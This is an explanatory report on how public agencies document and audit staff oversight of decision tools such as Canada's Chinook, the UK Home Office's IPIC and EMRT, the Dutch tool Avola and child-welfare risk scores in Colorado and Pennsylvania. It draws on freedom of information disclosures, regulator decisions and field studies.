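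This is a useful warning for anyone reading official records, but Wilson and colleagues offer an argument and no new data. They propose, but have not yet done, surveys and fieldwork on how often people override AI and how they describe their role. They also go too far in suggesting that a human with no evident effect on decisions is probably a sign of humanwashing, since the tool may be accurate or nobody may have measured the effect.

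Showing that an agency misled people takes more evidence than an incentive to do so. One example would be a draft in which officials described a brief check, followed by a later version that called it "human oversight". Another would be an agency that kept using the phrase after its own figures showed that staff almost never disagreed with the tool. The British reforms may offer a natural test because they make full automation easier to justify. If agencies overstate human involvement mainly to avoid Article 22, they should now do so less.

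Changing the vocabulary might help a little. Katie Schwarzmann's *The Computer Says So* (2024) compares immigration tools in Britain, Canada and the United States, and recommends "chain of decision-making" instead of "human in the loop". Her phrase at least prompts a reader to look for more than one person, though a department could use it just as vaguely.

### Chinook and the definition of AI

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used a tool called Chinook since 2018. It condenses complicated visa files so that officers can decide applications much faster. Immigration lawyers and advocates objected that officers sometimes relied on the condensed version without reviewing the whole application. They also criticised standard refusal templates for producing reasons that seemed to have little to do with the applicant's evidence.

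IRCC maintains that Chinook is not AI. Das and colleagues report in the visa study that the department calls it a tool based on Microsoft Excel that does not make decisions. That may well be accurate, but it doesn't address the lawyers' objection. An officer using Chinook still has to decide whether the summary is enough or the full file is needed, and that choice matters just as much with a spreadsheet as with a language model.

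Chinook does not appear by name in the federal AI register. In their earlier study of the register, Das and colleagues could not establish whether the government had excluded it or listed it under another name. They use this case to argue that definitions determine which tools the public can hold anyone accountable for. The department has other systems in the register and had already stated publicly that Chinook was not AI. It plausibly left Chinook out because it did not consider it AI, but this is not proven.

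The best evidence would be a list of the tools IRCC considered for the register and rejected, with its reasons. An investigator should also ask how the department applied the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which can cover software that summarises files for officers even if it is not AI. Calling Chinook a spreadsheet might explain why it is missing from the AI register, but the directive could still apply to it.

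A request for information can also miss relevant systems because of how a term is defined. The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) uses "automated decision-making" as shorthand for solely automated decisions with significant effects, while the Canadian directive uses the phrase much more broadly. A journalist who asks a British department for its "automated decision-making systems" could receive a truthful list that leaves out every tool with a meaningful human role, even though those tools involve the most staff work to examine. It is safer to describe the function, for example "any software that summarises, sorts or flags applications before an officer decides them".

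### A long form with little room for staff

IRCC has published an impact assessment for a different tool, which sorts temporary resident visa applications from people outside Canada into tiers by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility of some applicants. Das and colleagues used ADMAPS as a guide in examining the assessment and a peer review of the tool by Canada's National Research Council.

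According to the assessment, only officers refuse applications, and they make the final decision on every one. When the tool finds an applicant eligible, an officer still checks whether the person is admissible to Canada, and can reconsider eligibility if something in the file casts doubt on it. The department does not give officers the tool's rules or its analysis of the application.

This is much more than most register entries contain about staff. Keeping the rules from officers may protect their judgement, since they cannot defer to a risk rating they never see. It also makes some mistakes harder to catch, because an officer who notices that simple applications keep arriving in the tier for complex ones has no rule to check them against. Officers may still draw conclusions from what they can see, such as whether an application arrives with its eligibility already approved.

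The assessment has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which ask for a long answer, and another 41 about what the department has done to reduce the risks. Departments answer most questions by choosing from a fixed set of options, and the form converts their choices into scores that determine the impact level. This makes the form quick to score and tools easy to compare, but a department can confirm that it has a process for recording overrides without revealing who makes them or how many there are.

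The missing numbers could be important. An override log might show how often officers reopened eligibility after the tool had approved it, but not how often they disagreed with the tool's choice of tier if they had no way to know or challenge the reasons for that choice. Someone reading a low total would need to know which kinds of disagreement the log could record.

The assessment lists override logging alongside bias tests, audit trails and records of changes, and repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public. Das and colleagues do not specify which ones, so an auditor should request the override log by name, and the instructions for filling it in, rather than assume that the department has already refused to release it.

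The reviewers concentrated on the statistical model, so the peer review does not fill the gap in the record on staff work. They explained that the model was a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of branching tests, and supported retraining it every three months. They also suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The public can learn how often the department retrains the model, but not how often officers reopen its approvals.

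Form design is the best-supported explanation, since anyone can compare the questions with the answers. The same government published more about officers in this assessment than it usually did in the register, which had no column for human oversight. An investigator can test the explanation by sending a department the missing questions. If the department answers promptly and in detail, the form was probably the problem, but if its answers are still vague, there must be another reason. Form design cannot explain why existing materials remain unpublished, because somebody has to decide whether to release them.

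### Secrecy and gaming

Agencies often defend secrecy by arguing that applicants would game the system if they knew how it worked. If a visa tool automatically approved anyone with more than $10,000 in savings, for example, some applicants would borrow the money for a day and photograph their bank balance. An agency has a reasonable case for withholding a rule like this, at least from the public.

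The argument is much weaker for most information about staff. An applicant gains almost nothing from knowing that officers override 4% of recommendations or that their training lasts two days. But if a benefits agency revealed that staff checked documents only for claims above a certain amount, dishonest claimants would keep their claims below that amount. An agency should therefore have to defend each omission separately, because a good reason for withholding a threshold doesn't justify withholding the name of the team that handles complaints.

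Secrecy doesn't stop applicants from trying to work out the rules, either. For the visa study, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from Reddit forums about immigration to Canada and used software to group them by subject. About 5% of the posts fell into three groups specifically about temporary resident visas. People described their refusals, compared waiting times and advised each other on what to submit. They recommended proof of property and letters from employers, and warned applicants not to suggest that they might want to immigrate later.

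In one post, someone wrote about a friend who needed a visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada on the way to Japan. The friend had reported C$1,500 for the stay, but the refusal letter described his finances as insufficient, and the poster wanted to know why. Officers make all the refusals, so the answer would have to come from an officer's reasoning, and publishing the tool's rules might not have helped.

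These posts show that applicants already coach one another, mostly by guesswork. Disclosure could still do harm, because accurate advice could help dishonest applicants more than guesses do. The sample is small, and people who had trouble with an application are probably more likely to post.

Commercial secrecy is a separate defence, and SCHUFA relied on it when it withheld the weights in its credit scores. A supplier might use the same argument to protect the code behind a government tool, but its trade secrets seem less likely to cover how public employees use the results.

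Sometimes people do not even learn that a tool played a part. Schwarzmann, who represents migrants in Britain, wrote in 2024 that none of her clients had been notified of one, although Home Office policies increasingly mentioned them. One lawyer's clients are not a random sample of applicants, but her account suggests that the secrecy can extend well beyond the details that would help someone cheat.

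Written refusals to release information are the best place to look for evidence of secrecy. A convincing refusal identifies the document, the legal exemption and the harm that disclosure would cause. If an agency says disclosure would help applicants game the system, an ombudsman with confidential access can ask to see the same material privately. The agency would find it much harder to justify refusing the ombudsman, who would not use the material to game the system. So far, there is little direct evidence that agencies leave staff work, as distinct from the tool's rules, out of the record to prevent gaming.

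### Work that nobody writes down

A department cannot publish details of staff work it does not know about. Caseworkers do a lot of what researchers call "invisible work", meaning tasks that an organisation depends on but does not officially recognise. Some of this work leaves traces in files, but the people who write public records may never read those files.

Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, looked for such traces in casenotes from the same Midwestern agency that the ADMAPS researchers studied. Caseworkers there write detailed accounts of their dealings with families. The study used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. A person then reads examples and decides what subject each group represents. The researchers followed the main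 subjects over time and compared families by how much contact they had with the agency.

The notes showed caseworkers going beyond their job duties and filling gaps left by legislation. The earlier fieldwork had missed these patterns, probably in part because an observer sees only some meetings and home visits, while the notes cover a case from beginning to end. An auditor may therefore find a practice in the files that is missing from the manual and even from staff interviews.

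Casenotes also leave things out. The agency shares information from them with parents' lawyers, the district attorney's office and the judge, so caseworkers know that what they write may matter in court. The agency's guidelines for recording a family visit cover the interaction, any concerns, communication and special considerations, but not software. A caseworker who raised a child's assessment score to protect a foster placement, as some did in the ADMAPS study, would have good reason not to write that down.

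Other work goes unrecorded because staff do it in conversation. Saxena and colleagues cite research by Ammitzbøll Flügge and colleagues on how caseworkers in Danish job placement make decisions together. If two colleagues discuss an unemployed person's prospects and one of them then enters a category in the system, the file will probably name only one decision maker. An auditor who relied on the file would miss the discussion that settled the case.

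This research is good evidence that official descriptions miss some casework. It is weaker evidence about decision tools, because the casenote study examined child-welfare work in general, not specifically how staff used software. It also covers a single agency, and another team might have interpreted the groups of words differently.

To find out whether a public record omits staff work out of ignorance, an investigator can ask who wrote it and whom they consulted. If the author spoke only to the software team, the omission may be innocent. The investigator can then compare the written procedure with a sample of casenotes. Managers could have found a practice that appears repeatedly in the notes, so they have less excuse for leaving it out. If a practice appears in neither the procedure nor the notes, someone may have to watch the work to discover it.

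### The case for short records

Agencies also have good reasons to keep records short, including the time that full entries would take. If interviewing staff and writing a full entry took two working days for each of the 409 systems in Canada's register, one person would need 818 working days, or nearly four years. Much of that time would go to documenting translation and search tools, so it would make more sense to start with the systems that affect people's cases.

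When the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act, they noted that late standards and delays in setting up national oversight had made the burden of compliance heavier than expected. They also weakened a duty concerning staff knowledge of AI, so that organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level but must take measures to support its development. The lawmakers were especially concerned about smaller businesses, so their reasoning applies less well to a national tax authority than to a village council.

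Security is another reason. Canada's register contains few details about some systems that protect computer networks and detect prohibited items at airports, and Das and colleagues accept that some of this vagueness may be intentional. Publishing a list of what airport screeners tend to miss would be dangerous. But a department could say that screeners receive training and that a supervisor reviews disputed alarms, without revealing how to get anything past them.

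The argument from readability is stronger than it may seem, because a long record can bury the few facts that a worried applicant needs, and most people will not read an impact assessment with 106 questions. But a short entry has room for the most useful information about staff in IRCC's assessment, which would fit in two sentences: officers make every refusal, and they do not know the rules the tool used to sort the application.

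## Tracing the points where staff decide

A two-sentence entry may be enough for an applicant, but an auditor judging the staff's work needs to know where someone could have changed the result. The most direct way to find out is to follow one case through the tool, from the first piece of data to the last complaint.

### Seven points in a case

At each point, the auditor needs to know who can change the result, what they can see, how long they have, and what makes changing it harder than leaving it alone, such as an extra form or a supervisor who wants an explanation. An official with full authority to reject a recommendation may rarely do so if every rejection takes twenty minutes to justify and forty other cases are waiting.

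| Point in the case | What to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Who can correct a wrong record, and does the correction reach every system that copied it? | Data-entry manuals, correction requests |
| Rules and thresholds | Who chose the conditions or the cut-off, and who can change them? | Specifications, change requests, data protection assessments |
| Flag or score | Does anyone see the output before it takes effect? | Technical documents, data protection assessments |
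| Review screen | What information does the official see, and what must they do to disagree? | User manuals, training guides |
| Supervisor approval | Does a supervisor check agreement with the tool, disagreement or both? | Managers' manuals, rules on who may sign off a decision |
| Notice to the person | Does the letter mention the tool and give reasons the person could check? | Letter templates, privacy notices |
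| Complaint | Can the person handling it change the result, and who else learns about the error? | Complaint procedures, court evidence |

Cases do not always pass through these points in order, and a complaint may send one back to data entry. Tracing one case is rarely enough, because disagreeing with the tool can be harder for some outputs than for others. In Allegheny County, call workers originally needed a supervisor's approval only to dismiss the highest-scoring reports, so an auditor would have had to trace one report above the threshold and one below it. It also helps to trace a case that the tool never flagged, since it may never have reached a review screen.

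An official can notice a mistake in the data and still have no way to fix it. In November 2026 the ICO, the data protection regulator, reprimanded the Home Office, which runs Britain's borders and immigration system, over a watch-list system named Helios. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), a dedicated team corrected errors in real time until Helios replaced an older platform on 2 October 2024. Users of Helios could not amend records and had to report mistakes to whoever owned the original data, but the Home Office had not set up a system for reporting them. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to work out whose record was wrong.

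In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. Staff probably noticed more errors than they reported, because the Home Office acknowledged that some may not have known how to report one. Border officers did not get even a temporary reporting system until October 2025. Meanwhile, according to the ICO, inaccurate data led officers to wrongly detain people for extra checks. To find a fault like this, an auditor has to trace corrections as well as cases, by picking a known error and checking whether anyone fixed it.

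### Getting the documents

User manuals and training guides are the best sources on the review screen, because they often contain screenshots and list the boxes staff have to fill in. A data protection assessment, in which an organisation sets out the risks of using people's data, is more useful for finding out where the data come from and what the tool is for. Evidence from court cases can show how an agency treated a particular person.

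Agencies seldom publish these documents, so an investigator usually has to ask for them, which can take a long time. One example is the Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool, which recommends which people immigration staff should deal with next and what action to consider. On 18 October 2023 someone asked the Home Office for its latest data protection assessment of the tool, the information caseworkers see with each recommendation, and all the training materials.

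ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records that the Home Office sent a redacted assessment about two weeks after the request. It refused to release the training materials or the information on the caseworkers' screens, citing an exemption for material that could harm immigration controls, and an internal review in March 2024 upheld the refusal. In May the requester complained to the ICO, which also enforces freedom of information law. The Home Office responded to the ICO's investigation only after the ICO issued a formal demand. It released redacted user guides on 1 October 2024, nearly a year after the request, and in November the ICO allowed the remaining redactions.

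The requester had also asked whether staff used IPIC for certain decisions, including applications to stay in Britain and bail conditions. The Home Office said no, and later told the ICO that it had to interpret requests literally. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports a broader range of uses in the training materials, which mention recommendations on bail conditions, EU citizens' settlement cases and "returns", meaning deportations.

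The Home Office answered that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should progress, never whether to grant or refuse anything, and the ICO accepted this. The two accounts may be compatible, since a tool can put someone at the top of a list for a bail review without recommending the result. A request for every action that IPIC can recommend would have been better, although the Home Office has refused to give Privacy International that information too.

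Besides freedom of information requests, Privacy International used documents from solicitors and from the Public Law Project, a legal charity. A person whose case went through a tool can also ask for their own data, which may reveal a recommendation missing from the decision letter. An ombudsman may be able to demand documents that nobody else can get, and some agencies cooperate with researchers voluntarily.

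Any of these people will do better if they can name the documents they want. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* is a useful model because it lists the annexes to a later complaint. The annexes include separate IPIC manuals for managers and caseworkers, training guides for several teams, a numbered version of the data protection assessment, and blank review forms. The version number matters because an assessment of an earlier release might not cover the screen staff use now.

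A released document may still leave out the most important parts. In *New report* (2026), Open Rights Group accuses officials of routinely citing national security to block requests about AI in immigration, and of redacting documents until they are meaningless. This is a campaign group's description. The IPIC guides are a partial exception because they disclose a lot about the review screen, but the Home Office has withheld much of the detail about the filters and groups of work that determine which cases reach that screen.

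### IPIC's rules and its review screen

IPIC applies "business rules", developed inside the Home Office, that include or exclude people who meet certain conditions. It does not learn from data. The rules start with the widest possible pool of records, which managers can narrow to suit their operational priorities. IPIC then lists the results in order of priority.

Frontline staff can narrow the list further. The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a user guide for staff who deal with migrants at reporting centres, explains that they search for cases by region, one or more types of action and a range of reporting dates, and can also filter by reporting centre or nationality. They then work from the top of the list. A caseworker who selects two nationalities will review those people and leave everyone else for another search. This choice could greatly affect the people on the list, but it would not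 appear in any count of accepted and rejected recommendations.

The guide shows that staff can filter by nationality, which Privacy International argues may be direct discrimination. An auditor would need a log of staff searches to find out whether they do this and whether they have a lawful reason.

A caseworker who opens a recommendation sees the person's details and can accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold. The Home Office tells staff to check the person's record in its main casework systems, especially the notes, before deciding, rather than relying only on the information in IPIC. This is sensible because the notes may record a recent illness or a change in family circumstances that a rule would miss.

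To accept, the caseworker clicks "accept" and clicks again to confirm, without having to give a reason. To reject, they must tick at least one reason from a list. If none fits, they tick "reason not listed" and write an explanation. For the listed reasons, the guide describes written detail as "desirable", and the screen marks the box as optional.

Privacy International describes a stricter rule, under which officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The rules may differ between teams, since the Home Office has several IPIC manuals, and those for deportation cases may not match those for reporting centres. An investigator therefore needs the manual for the team that handled the case. Under both versions, officials have to do more work in IPIC to reject a recommendation than to accept it.

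The difference could be smaller over the whole task. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation still has to book the action in Atlas, one of the casework systems, before anything happens to the person it concerns. Booking a visit or an interview might take longer than ticking a reason for rejection. The guide does not give times for either, so an auditor would have to time caseworkers doing both.

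The Home Office also has a good reason to ask staff why they reject recommendations, because their answers could help it find faulty rules. But it learns nothing about careless acceptances this way. It could reduce the imbalance by asking for a short reason in both cases, or for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

According to Privacy International, caseworkers also have longer to change a rejection than to change an acceptance. The group treats this as another push towards accepting. That is plausible, since caseworkers can reconsider a rejection, or be pressed to by a manager, after an acceptance would have become final. However, the longer period could also encourage rejections by making them feel less risky. The limits may also differ for a practical reason, since an acceptance is harder to undo once somebody has acted on it. Knowing the time limits is not enough to tell which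 effect is larger.

### Comparing the manuals with the Home Office's statements

The Home Office has given a consistent account of the staff's role. It told the ICO that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, that caseworkers always make the final decision, and that the department encourages them to reject unsuitable recommendations. Nothing in the guide for reporting centres contradicts this. But the guide is evidence only of what staff can do and what the Home Office tells them to do, so it supports some parts of the account better than others.

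| The Home Office's statement | What the guide proves about the design | What it cannot show about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers make the final decision. | They can accept, reject or hold a recommendation, and must check other records first. | How often they open those records before clicking |
| It encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. | The screen lets them reject, but asks for a reason. | How often they reject, and how managers react |
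| Accepting does not start any action. | Staff have to book the action separately. | How often anyone reconsiders before booking it |
| There are no targets for accepting or rejecting. | Very little, since targets would normally be in other documents. | Whether staff feel pressure to get through cases quickly |

The statement about targets does not rule out pressure to work quickly. An office can have no target for acceptances and still expect each caseworker to clear thirty cases a day, which would favour whichever button was quicker. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets" but gives no figures. Team performance plans and staff appraisals would show whether caseworkers have such quotas, so an investigator should request those as well as the manual.

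The Home Office also said that it checks all its data and business rules once a year, using a random sample from a feature or rule. This seems to test whether the rules pick out the right people. It may not test whether caseworkers reviewed those people's records properly, and the Home Office should be able to say whether it does.

The ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation partly because the user guides supported it. But the ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of some documents secret. It did not observe staff or publish an analysis of their decisions, so its notice is not a finding that human review works.

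The Home Office may already have the data to measure overrides, which the manual cannot provide. IPIC has separate tabs for accepted, rejected and held cases, each with a running total, and the manual's contents include a lesson on "MI Reports", which presumably means management information. An investigator could ask for monthly totals by team and type of action, with the reasons for rejection.

### Privacy International's complaint

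On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT). The Home Office uses EMRT in its quarterly reviews of migrants who wear GPS ankle tags. The tool recommends whether someone should keep the tag or move to a device they carry. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* argues that both tools lack adequate human review and use "design nudges" that encourage staff to accept recommendations. It argues that this may amount to solely automated decision-making in some cases.

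The argument about human review seems stronger for one part of EMRT than for IPIC. EMRT calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a person must wear an ankle tag, and Privacy International says no person plays a meaningful part in producing it. The group also found signs of an unpublished policy of automatically treating any loss of contact with a tag as a breach of bail. If that is right, a flat battery could count against someone before a reviewer opened the case. With IPIC, by contrast, a caseworker has to make at least two separate entries before anything happens.

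Neither tool's documents establish how long a reviewer has for each case. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* cites Home Office figures showing that staff used EMRT for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. If those were all working days, a single reviewer would have had about 20 minutes for each case, while a team of ten would have had more than three hours. Without the number of reviewers, an auditor can infer almost nothing from the total about how careful they were.

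The complaint also concerns notice. Privacy International reports that tag wearers received inconsistent and incomplete information about EMRT, and that people subject to IPIC were not told how it affected them. Someone who does not know about a recommendation cannot point out that it relied on an old address. The Home Office could fix this by adding a sentence to its letters, without publishing its rules.

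Privacy International asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to make the department comply with the law. As of December 2026 there is no public ruling, and the group's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, gives no outcome. The Computer Weekly headline announced an investigation, but the article describes only the complaint and the action Privacy International wanted from the ICO.

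The lack of a ruling does not show that the tools are lawful. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics of the ICO's general handling of complaints had threatened legal action, accusing it of "ignoring" thousands of them. Complaints can still lead to enforcement. Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging* recounts the organisation's August 2022 complaint about the GPS tagging of migrants. The ICO later issued an enforcement notice against the Home Office, finding that it had failed to assess how intrusive constant tracking was.

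### Avola and the safety-analysis method

Following a case forward can miss people who never handle it, such as the managers who decide whether to count errors. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an industrial safety method engineers developed for fields such as aviation and energy, is better at finding them. It treats an accident as a failure to control a whole system, rather than just the result of a broken part or a careless operator.

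*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a "business rule engine", software that applies the law as coded rules, and legal experts check the code. The municipality, which the study does not name, classes Avola as high risk in its algorithm register and emphasises there that the tool does not decide anything automatically because the caseworker has the final say.

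STPA has four steps, which analysts repeat as they learn more:

1. They name the losses they want to prevent. For Avola, one is the wrongful denial of benefits.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. Arrows pointing down represent control, such as a caseworker deciding a claim or politicians approving a tool. Arrows pointing up represent feedback, such as complaints and error reports.
3. They look for unsafe control actions, which could cause a loss in bad conditions. An action may be missing when someone needs it, for example, or come too late. If a caseworker approves a wrong recommendation, the missing action is the override.
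4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe action could come about and why nobody stopped it.

The second step adds the most to an ordinary case trace. A caseworker might correct one claim, but without an arrow leading back to the people who maintain the rules, the next caseworker will face the same error.

Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two staff from a municipal ombudsman, and two people from civil society organisations. Only six of them did the mapping, in two three-hour workshops. They started from a draft map based mainly on the register, with eleven questions to guide them. Each person spent 40 minutes marking missing people, institutions and connections, then discussed the map with the others. The researchers combined the six maps and did the rest of the safety analysis themselves.

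The groups noticed different gaps in the map. Municipal staff added the politicians who commission and approve tools, while the civil society participants added other places to complain, including the courts and the data protection authority. The ombudsman staff added the least. One of them remarked that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map, a fair criticism, since the method represents people as boxes.

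No caseworker, benefit claimant or software developer took part, so the maps are a good source of questions about Avola but weak evidence about how caseworkers use it. For instance, one civil society participant suspected that caseworkers might be short of time and reluctant to disagree with Avola if they had to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check. This would be much the same kind of extra work as filling in IPIC's rejection form. An auditor could test the suspicion in an afternoon by asking for the justification form and a few completed examples.

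### How old data could lead to a wrongful denial

An ombudsman employee suggested that Avola's check against government databases might fail because the data were out of date. De Troya and colleagues developed this into a scenario in which a person forgets to report a change, or a server fault stops an update. Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts and recommends a denial. The caseworker trusts Avola because it "implements the law", does not notice the mistake, and refuses benefits to someone who is entitled to them.

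Suppose an applicant's partner moved out last month, but the population register still lists both at the same address. If Avola counts the partner's income, the applicant may appear too well off to qualify. The caseworker has the authority to correct this, but can't use it if the screen shows only "not eligible". They would need to see which income Avola counted and when the address was last confirmed. They would also need time to call the applicant, and a way to correct the result without waiting weeks for the register to be updated.

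This scenario is hypothetical. The study does not report that Avola has ever wrongly denied anyone benefits for this reason, and STPA does not estimate how often that might happen. STPA does identify what would have to go wrong, so an auditor knows to request a screenshot of the eligibility result, the age of the data in a sample of refusals, and the instructions for dealing with a disputed record.

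The municipality did not track any error metrics for Avola, so it could not have supplied an error rate. The public register mentions the internal assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights only with a "yes", but municipal staff gave the assessment to De Troya and colleagues, who found no evidence of rights violations in it. Where the form asked for error metrics, the municipality had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them, which it could not have known without counting them in some way. The software company may have tested Avola more thoroughly. A member of the municipal staff suggested that the municipality lacked the expertise or resources to complete the assessment properly.

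Complaints could make up for some of this, but the municipality passes each one to the responsible caseworker, who may correct that decision without realising that colleagues have seen the same fault. The municipality also sends incident reports to the software company, though the participants could not tell whether these described people's cases or were technical logs. An auditor could take the last fifty complaints that led to a changed decision, count how many involved out-of-date data, and check whether anyone had asked for a change to Avola or its data checks.

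## Finding out how staff read outputs and how they are trained

The Home Office tells caseworkers who use IPIC that they must check a person's other records before accepting a recommendation. An auditor has to talk to caseworkers or watch them work to find out whether they do this and what they think the recommendation means. Much of the best evidence of this kind comes from American child-protection agencies, which have let researchers interview staff, sit beside them and record their meetings.

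### Asking, watching and recording

Interviews are the quickest way to learn what staff believe about a tool and what worries them about it. They are weaker evidence of what staff do, because people forget, tidy up their reasons afterwards, and may not admit to ignoring an instruction. Interviewers can also ask about a tool in terms that staff don't use. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes two years of fieldwork in the Wisconsin child-welfare system. Staff all recognised the names of their assessments but did not think of them as algorithms, even when the automated parts routinely frustrated them. Asking them about "the algorithm" might have produced very little. Asking about a particular form or screen, and the last case in which it caused trouble, works better.

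Watching staff use a tool can show that their beliefs about it are mistaken, which an interview alone might not reveal. When Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the Allegheny County hotline for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), one call screener told them that the allegations in a report had no effect on the risk score. The screener then added allegations of neglect and substance abuse to an old truancy case, reran the tool, and saw the score go up.

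Observation is slow, though. The researchers watched call screeners take 32 calls, and only seven led to a recommendation that used the tool. A problem that comes up once a month would probably not appear in seven decisions, and staff may be more careful while being watched.

A recording preserves the words people used while deciding, and several researchers can read the same transcript and compare their interpretations. It captures only what people say aloud, so it works better for a team in a meeting than for an official alone at a screen.

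### Douglas County's recorded meetings

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county filmed 52 meetings but properly saved only 41 of the recordings, which cover 207 reports. In a randomised trial, only some of the teams could see scores from a new tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide. The article does not state how many of the 207 reports those teams handled.

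The tool uses 460 pieces of data to score a child's risk of removal from home within two years on a scale from 1 to 20. Children who scored below 9 had a less than 5% chance of removal, while those who scored 20 had a 35% chance. The tool does not use the report the team is discussing. Caseworkers reviewed the family's history and the new report and formed a view before they opened the score.

When the score matched a team's view, the team moved on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. The teams looked for faults in the tool only when its score differed from their view, which is a weakness in the procedure because a tool and a team can both be wrong in the same way.

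The teams learned little from scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the removal rate for each score, which would have helped, but nobody discussed it. The teams had to either investigate or close the report and could not postpone the decision, and the county had not told them which scores should count as high.

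Very high and very low scores got more attention. Caseworkers expected a high score for any family with a long record, and sometimes made a game of guessing it. In one meeting a caseworker guessed 8, and the reply was "That's a fair guess. Umm, 15." Someone then asked whether the family had a history and was told "no not too bad". The next remark was "Yeah, I'm gonna stick with 8."

When a score surprised caseworkers, they usually attributed it to the tool's reliance on old data. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. Others pointed out that the tool could not account for a recent divorce or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. These objections were reasonable because the score did not take the current report into account, but some other explanations were guesses. For example, caseworkers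 assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, although this tool did not use parents' criminal records. When staff explain away a score, an auditor should check their explanation against the tool's list of inputs.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16. "The only thing that is keeping me on the fence is the lacerations," one caseworker said. A colleague replied, "But that could also be from scratching." The first caseworker answered that the people reporting the injury "can't rule it out", and the team reversed its decision. The score added no information about the injury, but because of it the team took their doubts more seriously. In the other case, a team saw a score of 20 and alerted colleagues already handling an earlier report about the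 same child.

The researchers also tested for an association between higher scores and decisions to investigate, and found no significant one. This is weak evidence that scores had no influence, because the margin of error is wide. A score ten points higher could have cut the odds of an investigation by more than half or raised them by almost 80%. Even a significant association would not have proved influence, since the same troubled history may both raise a score and lead a caseworker to investigate. The transcripts are better evidence here than the regression, because they show people dismissing scores and giving their reasons.

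The recordings come from only one county, soon after it introduced the tool and before its teams moved online during the pandemic. The caseworkers knew about the cameras, and one remarked, "this is why they're watching us". Eiermann and colleagues thought selective self-censorship unlikely because people chatted freely about their personal interests. Outsiders cannot check the interpretation against the transcripts because they are confidential, and the researchers must eventually destroy them.

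### What Allegheny's staff knew and believed

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. The county has since changed the tool's software, so the study describes how people worked with an earlier version. It is still the most detailed account of how staff come to rely on a score that nobody has fully explained to them.

The call screeners knew things that the model's score did not reflect. In one case, including a child's father in the tool's inputs seemed to have raised the score, but staff knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. Staff also learned to recognise what they called "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other. Each report could raise the score even if the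 child was in no more danger.

Since 2018 the model had taken some account of allegations, but only as broad categories such as "Parent/Child Conflict", so call screeners could not enter the details that made an allegation alarming or trivial. One participant entered fewer of these categories when they seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. This would not show up as an override, and neither would the scores that caseworkers raised to protect foster placements.

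Staff had learned about the model mostly by trial and error. They bet on scores, discussed surprising ones with nearby colleagues, and compared scores with and without a particular relative included. They were right that repeated reports and very young children tended to raise the score. They also thought that larger families scored higher, but the model gave a negative weight to the number of children. Some still believed that it used public welfare records, which the county had removed in November 2018. One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, and a call screener compared using the tool to "religious faith".

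The county had told its staff little about the model so that they could not manipulate it, although it published the technical documentation online. Its fear was reasonable, given what caseworkers in Wisconsin did with their own assessment. But staff experimented anyway, and the secrecy left them with several wrong ideas about what they were looking at.

Staff relied on the tool only partly because they trusted it. Supervisors and call screeners knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode the highest scores. Nobody was sure whether there was an acceptable number of overrides, but some thought they had exceeded it in certain months. One participant explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool", and some admitted following a high score against their own judgement. An override also required a written explanation, which staff found tedious.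 When they used the form to question a score, they tended to receive a defence of the score, and several had stopped questioning scores this way.

There was also pressure in the other direction. One supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to avoid burdening the caseworkers who would have had to investigate it. A call screener estimated that following the tool every time would require at least 50% more caseworkers. These are the impressions of 13 people, and the study does not establish that managers had set a limit on overrides. It does show that an official may agree with a score because of paperwork, workload or fear of criticism, and that an auditor could not identify these reasons from the decision alone.

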